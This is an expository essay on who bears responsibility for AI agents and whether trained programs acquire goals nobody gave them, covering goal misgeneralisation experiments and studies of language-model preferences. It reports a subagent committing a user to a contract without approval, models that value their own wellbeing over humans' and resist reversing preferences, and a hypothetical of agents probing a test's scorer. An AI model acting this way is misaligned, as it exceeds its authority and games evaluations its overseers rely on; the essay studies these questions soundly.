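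The subagent can't be held responsible for the contract, because it has no money to pay for the gas and no reputation to lose, and it may not exist by the evening. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that we should count the people around a program as part of the AI system. They list the researchers, those who decide to launch the system, those who set up the institutions it works in, and those who monitor it, maintain it and step in when necessary. They think that talk of autonomous machines leads us to overlook these people, and they call this sociotechnical blindness.

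The developer, the manager and the supplier each bear responsibility according to what they could have foreseen and prevented, and what they had agreed to do. If the developer promised that the agents would never commit a user to anything without asking, most of the blame falls on the developer. If the manager switched off a setting that asked for confirmation, more of it falls on her. If the supplier hid the two-year term at the bottom of a page that no human customer would have read either, the supplier deserves some of it too.

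Wiener's point about speed applies here, because the subagent may have accepted the terms within a second, too quickly for anyone to intervene. People can still be responsible for an earlier choice, since someone could have required the program to wait for a person's approval before accepting any terms. The manager and the developer didn't need to foresee this particular contract, only that a program told to get a firm price might agree to something in order to get it.

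## Can a machine acquire purposes that nobody gave it?

The subagent that committed the office to a gas contract got its goal from its instructions, even though nobody had asked for a contract. Other machines seem to acquire goals that are not in anyone's instructions. This can happen when a machine learns, a possibility cyberneticians were discussing in the 1950s.

### Three chess players

In his 1952 lecture on ethical robots, McCulloch imagined three kinds of machine that might play chess equally well. All of them have feedback loops that make them want to play and to win, but they come to obey the rules in different ways. A "naturally virtuous" machine has its parts connected so that it can't make an illegal move. A "moral" machine has the rules in its program, which McCulloch compared to having a revealed religion. An "ethical" machine starts without the rules. Its opponents stop playing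 whenever it breaks one, and because it wants to play, it gradually works out which moves they will accept.

McCulloch called only the ethical machine free, because its makers neither told it what it ought to do nor made it unable to misbehave. It can also learn checkers or Go if it finds others playing them. Its makers gave it its two highest goals, but it acquired the standards for pursuing them on its own.

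Those standards still come from the opponents, who already knew the rules. But the machine can also arrive at a rule that nobody holds. McCulloch expected it to conclude early that a player may never move two pieces at once, and to be dismayed the first time an opponent castled, moving the king and a rook in one turn. If none of its opponents ever castled, it would follow this rule indefinitely, although neither they nor its makers had ever believed it. Similarly, if an opponent always cheated in the same way, the machine would take the cheating to be part of the game.

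In *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, Wiener defined a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and adjusts the rule to do better by a criterion of merit. Someone has to choose the criterion but doesn't have to choose the resulting rule. Samuel argued that a machine can't change itself until someone has instructed it how to proceed. His argument therefore covers the criterion and the method of adjustment, but not everything they produce.

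Wiener thought this was relevant to an old religious puzzle. In the Book of Job, God plays a game against the Devil, whom God created and who seems to get all his power to act from God. Wiener asked whether any maker can play a real game against something it has made. The checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers suggest that a human maker can play such a game and lose.

### Machines that can answer

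Pask drew a different distinction in 1969, between taciturn and language-oriented systems. An observer has to discover a taciturn system's goal, or simply assert one. A language-oriented system can describe its goals, and anyone who knows its language can ask it to adopt one. The office thermostat is taciturn, while a language model seems to be language-oriented, since it accepts a request to research the semiconductor shortage and can explain what it is trying to find out.

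Nobody can ask the thermostat whether 21 degrees is its own goal or only the manager's. A language-oriented system adds a new kind of evidence about ownership because it can accept a goal, object to it, or name one that nobody mentioned. If it names a goal that differs from its instructions, an investigator has a reason to look for a purpose that nobody gave it.

But the reason may be weak, because a system can describe its goals wrongly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies that found that what language models say they value often differs from what they choose. Investigators therefore have to study a language model partly by watching what it does, as they would if it said little about itself.

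### What training passes on

In a control hierarchy, the supervisor sends the thermostat a number, which becomes the thermostat's goal. In training, the trainer chooses either a reward, which is a rule for scoring what the program does, or a set of examples for it to imitate. A training procedure then makes many small changes to the program's internal connections, in whatever direction improves the score, but it never copies the reward itself into the program. When training ends, the trainer usually switches the reward off, and the program keeps whatever dispositions happened to score well.

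Suppose the office manager replaces the supervisor with a program that learns how to set the thermostat. An engineer trains it through a mild autumn, giving it a point for every hour in which the occupants feel close to 21 degrees. The walls stay warm all season, so the air temperature and the felt temperature are always the same. Call the engineer's reward R, and call R′ the reward that the program would get if the engineer gave points for air at 21 degrees instead. Then

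R = R′ in every hour of training,

so the training can't favour a program that keeps people at 21 over one that keeps the air at 21. The result depends on which of these is easier to learn, and the air is probably easier, because the program can read it from a single sensor. In January the wall turns cold. A program that has learned to keep the air at 21 now leaves the occupants feeling 19.

If the autumn had included a few days with a cold wall, a program that responded only to air temperature would have lost points on those days. Further training would have pushed it towards responding to the felt temperature instead.

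### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this effect in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a program earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one its trainers used. If the program instead stops doing anything sensible, they call it a failure of capability.

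To make "appears to pursue" more exact, they compare two explanations of the path that a program takes. One is that it is pursuing some goal or other, and the other is that it is a device following a fixed rule. If we write τ for the path, misgeneralisation requires low reward and

p(τ if pursuing a goal) > p(τ if following a fixed rule),

where each probability is an average over many possible goals or rules. They tried this on a small grid. A program that kept travelling to the place where its target used to be counted as pursuing a goal, with a probability of 0.9999. A program that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started from somewhere else, scored 0.07.

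Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward contained no mistake. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the program still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

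The effect was easy to reduce. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the program went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the program collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program also came to pursue the coin when it kept learning in the new levels, although it received no information about reward there.

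The program's run to the right-hand end was consistent with at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

The program had two parts, however, and they had learned different things. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is likely to follow from the current situation. These estimates guide the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the player was just short of the wall. Across 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

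During training the critic is a level above the actor, like a manager in Dayan and Hinton's feudal system. The reward was for the coin, but the critic learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor learned to go right. The goal changed each time it passed down a level. Nobody noticed during training because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were all in the same place.

In another of their experiments, a program moved through a maze containing keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Langosco and colleagues then supplied twice as many keys as chests. The program treated keys as an end in themselves, going out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

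These experiments used small networks, each trained on a single game. They show that goals can change in this way under a correct reward, but not how often this happens in today's much larger systems.

### Preferences in language models

Unassigned goals are harder to detect in a language model, because its training has several stages and no single reward to compare its behaviour with. Researchers have instead asked whether a model's choices are consistent enough with one another to suggest that it has goals at all.

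Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from the gift of a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, then swapped the order and asked again. They fitted the answers with a formula in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

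P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in value into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose the one with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a circular preference of the kind McCulloch described, compared with the quarter expected if a model answered at random.

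Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made choices that implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models also tended to rank outcomes lower if those outcomes involved reversing their strongest preferences.

A consistent ranking isn't yet a purpose in Pask's strict sense. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the models represent what they prefer, since they could predict an outcome's value from the model's internal activity. Their evidence that the models pursue what they prefer is weaker, because it comes from stated choices rather than actions. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

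Later researchers have disputed how stable these preferences are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five settings. One setting gave no context, and in the others the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments, one on countries and one on 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues.

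The order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another also varied, and for a typical pair the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven regions of the world. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other settings.

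Rewording the question had a much smaller effect than changing the setting. In the experiment on countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the setting made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons for one of the models, against 10 per cent for paraphrasing. The two effects are easy to confuse, and earlier research had mostly tested paraphrasing. Their study covers only English and a handful of settings. They also can't tell whether a new setting changed what a model preferred or only its guess about what the user wanted to read.

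In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested coherence differently. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A set about free speech, for instance, might run from weak legal protection to strong. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers weak protection to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer strong protection to that outcome.

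Across 100 such sets and 16 model configurations, the models' choices followed the right order through all seven versions only 59.5 per cent of the time on average. Scores for individual configurations ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. The models could nearly always tell which of two versions was better when shown them side by side, so they hadn't misunderstood the sets. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Letting a model reason before answering often helped. It raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25 to 58 per cent, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

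This result conflicts less with Mazeika and colleagues than it appears to, because Ajayi and colleagues used a much stricter test, in which one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps between neighbouring versions independently came out right 92 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would be right about 61 per cent of the time, which is close to the average they found. In most comparisons the choices did show a reliable trend across the versions. The test also relies on language models, since one wrote the sets and another helped to check them, though people reviewed them too.

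*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had a similar result. It asked models to choose between patients who needed a transplant, and found that their preferences changed with the order of the cases and with which patient came first in the question. Two studies from September 2026 found more stability. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which draws on 150,000 queries to language models and on the World Values Survey of human opinion, reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models, but it defines a model's values as a stable structure and so partly assumes the stability it reports. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) forced models to trade one value against another, and found that pressure moved them away from pleasure and exploration towards security and achievement, though only within limits. Its figures depend on another language model's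 judgments of the answers, which the researchers checked against human judgments.

Together, these studies suggest that current models have a rough order of preference that holds across most settings, while the finer details depend on the question and its context. An investigator who infers a model's aims from its answers in a single setting could easily mistake one of these details for a settled purpose.

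Nobody decided that GPT-4o should value Japanese lives above American ones, but the preference may have come from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models get larger, the preferences of those from different companies become more similar. They suspect this is because the companies train them on much the same text. A child picks up an accent from the neighbours in a similar way, without being taught.

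### New purposes or mistakes?

One interpretation of a program that ran past the coin is that it had acquired a new purpose. The other is that it made a mistake in carrying out the purpose its trainers gave it.

A mistake, in this sense, is a wrong step towards a goal that the system really has. McCulloch's ethical machine makes one when it concludes that nobody may move two pieces at once. It follows this false rule only because its goal is to keep its opponents playing, so when it sees an opponent castle, it has grounds to revise the rule by its own standards. Similarly, a courier with the wrong address has the goal of reaching that address, since she will take detours if a road is closed, but she will drop that goal as soon as somebody gives her the right address.

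The two interpretations therefore disagree about whether the system still has the assigned goal, at a level above the one that nobody assigned. An investigator can test this much as we tested Mr Smith's reasons for buying a newspaper, by making the lower goal stop serving the higher one and seeing whether the system drops the lower goal.

The program in the maze kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. This suggests that keys had become a goal in their own right, but doesn't prove it. A program that valued only chests might also have collected too many keys if it hadn't detected that keys were now plentiful. To rule out this explanation, an investigator has to show that the system had the relevant information and could use it.

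CoinRun provides better evidence on this point. The coin was visible on the screen, but the critic's estimates didn't rise when it appeared. As far as anyone could measure, neither part of the program treated the coin as valuable. Running past the coin was a mistake by the trainers' standard, but it is hard to find any goal of the program's own that this behavior failed to serve.

It doesn't follow that the program had a new purpose instead. It kept going right even after passing through the wall, and nothing in the experiment shows that it compared its position with a target. It may only have been disposed to move right and avoid obstacles, without trying to reach any particular state. The usual test for a goal would be to disturb the program. If it got back by an unfamiliar route whenever someone moved it to the left, the case for a goal would be stronger, though a general disposition to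 go right might produce much of the same behaviour.

Sometimes the trainers haven't settled what would count as a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem. That was a mistake only if the trainers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. Nothing in the training distinguished the two goals, so the program can hardly have got its instructions wrong.

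Langosco and colleagues also compare trained programs with human beings. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but most people care more about food or love. Few of us would say that a couple who decide not to have children are carrying out evolution's purpose badly. Unlike evolution, a program's trainers have a purpose, so they can judge the result a failure by that standard. But the comparison shows that selection can produce goals that differ from what it selected for, and that we don't ordinarily treat such goals as errors by those who have them.

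An investigator can also try explaining to a language-oriented system how its behaviour differs from the request. Suppose a research agent keeps looking for cheaper electricity when the manager asked only about gas. If the manager points this out and the agent goes back to gas, it had probably misread the request. If it can repeat the correction accurately but keeps looking for electricity, a misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation. Retraining the agent is less informative, because it might remove a misunderstanding or replace one purpose with another, and the behaviour afterwards could look the same.

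A harder case would be agents that take a test of their computing skills and spend most of their effort finding out how the test's scorer works, although nobody has assigned them that aim. Their behaviour would fit both interpretations. Knowing how a test is scored helps anyone do well in it, so the agents might be pursuing the goal they were given, by means their developers would have forbidden. Or training might have rewarded high scores so often that finding out about scorers had become a goal in itself, as collecting keys apparently did in the maze. An investigator could test which is true by giving the agents a task that nobody scores and telling them so. Agents that wanted the information only to do well would have no reason to look for a scorer. If they kept looking, even though they could correctly explain that there was none, it would be much harder to call their behaviour a mistake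 about the task.
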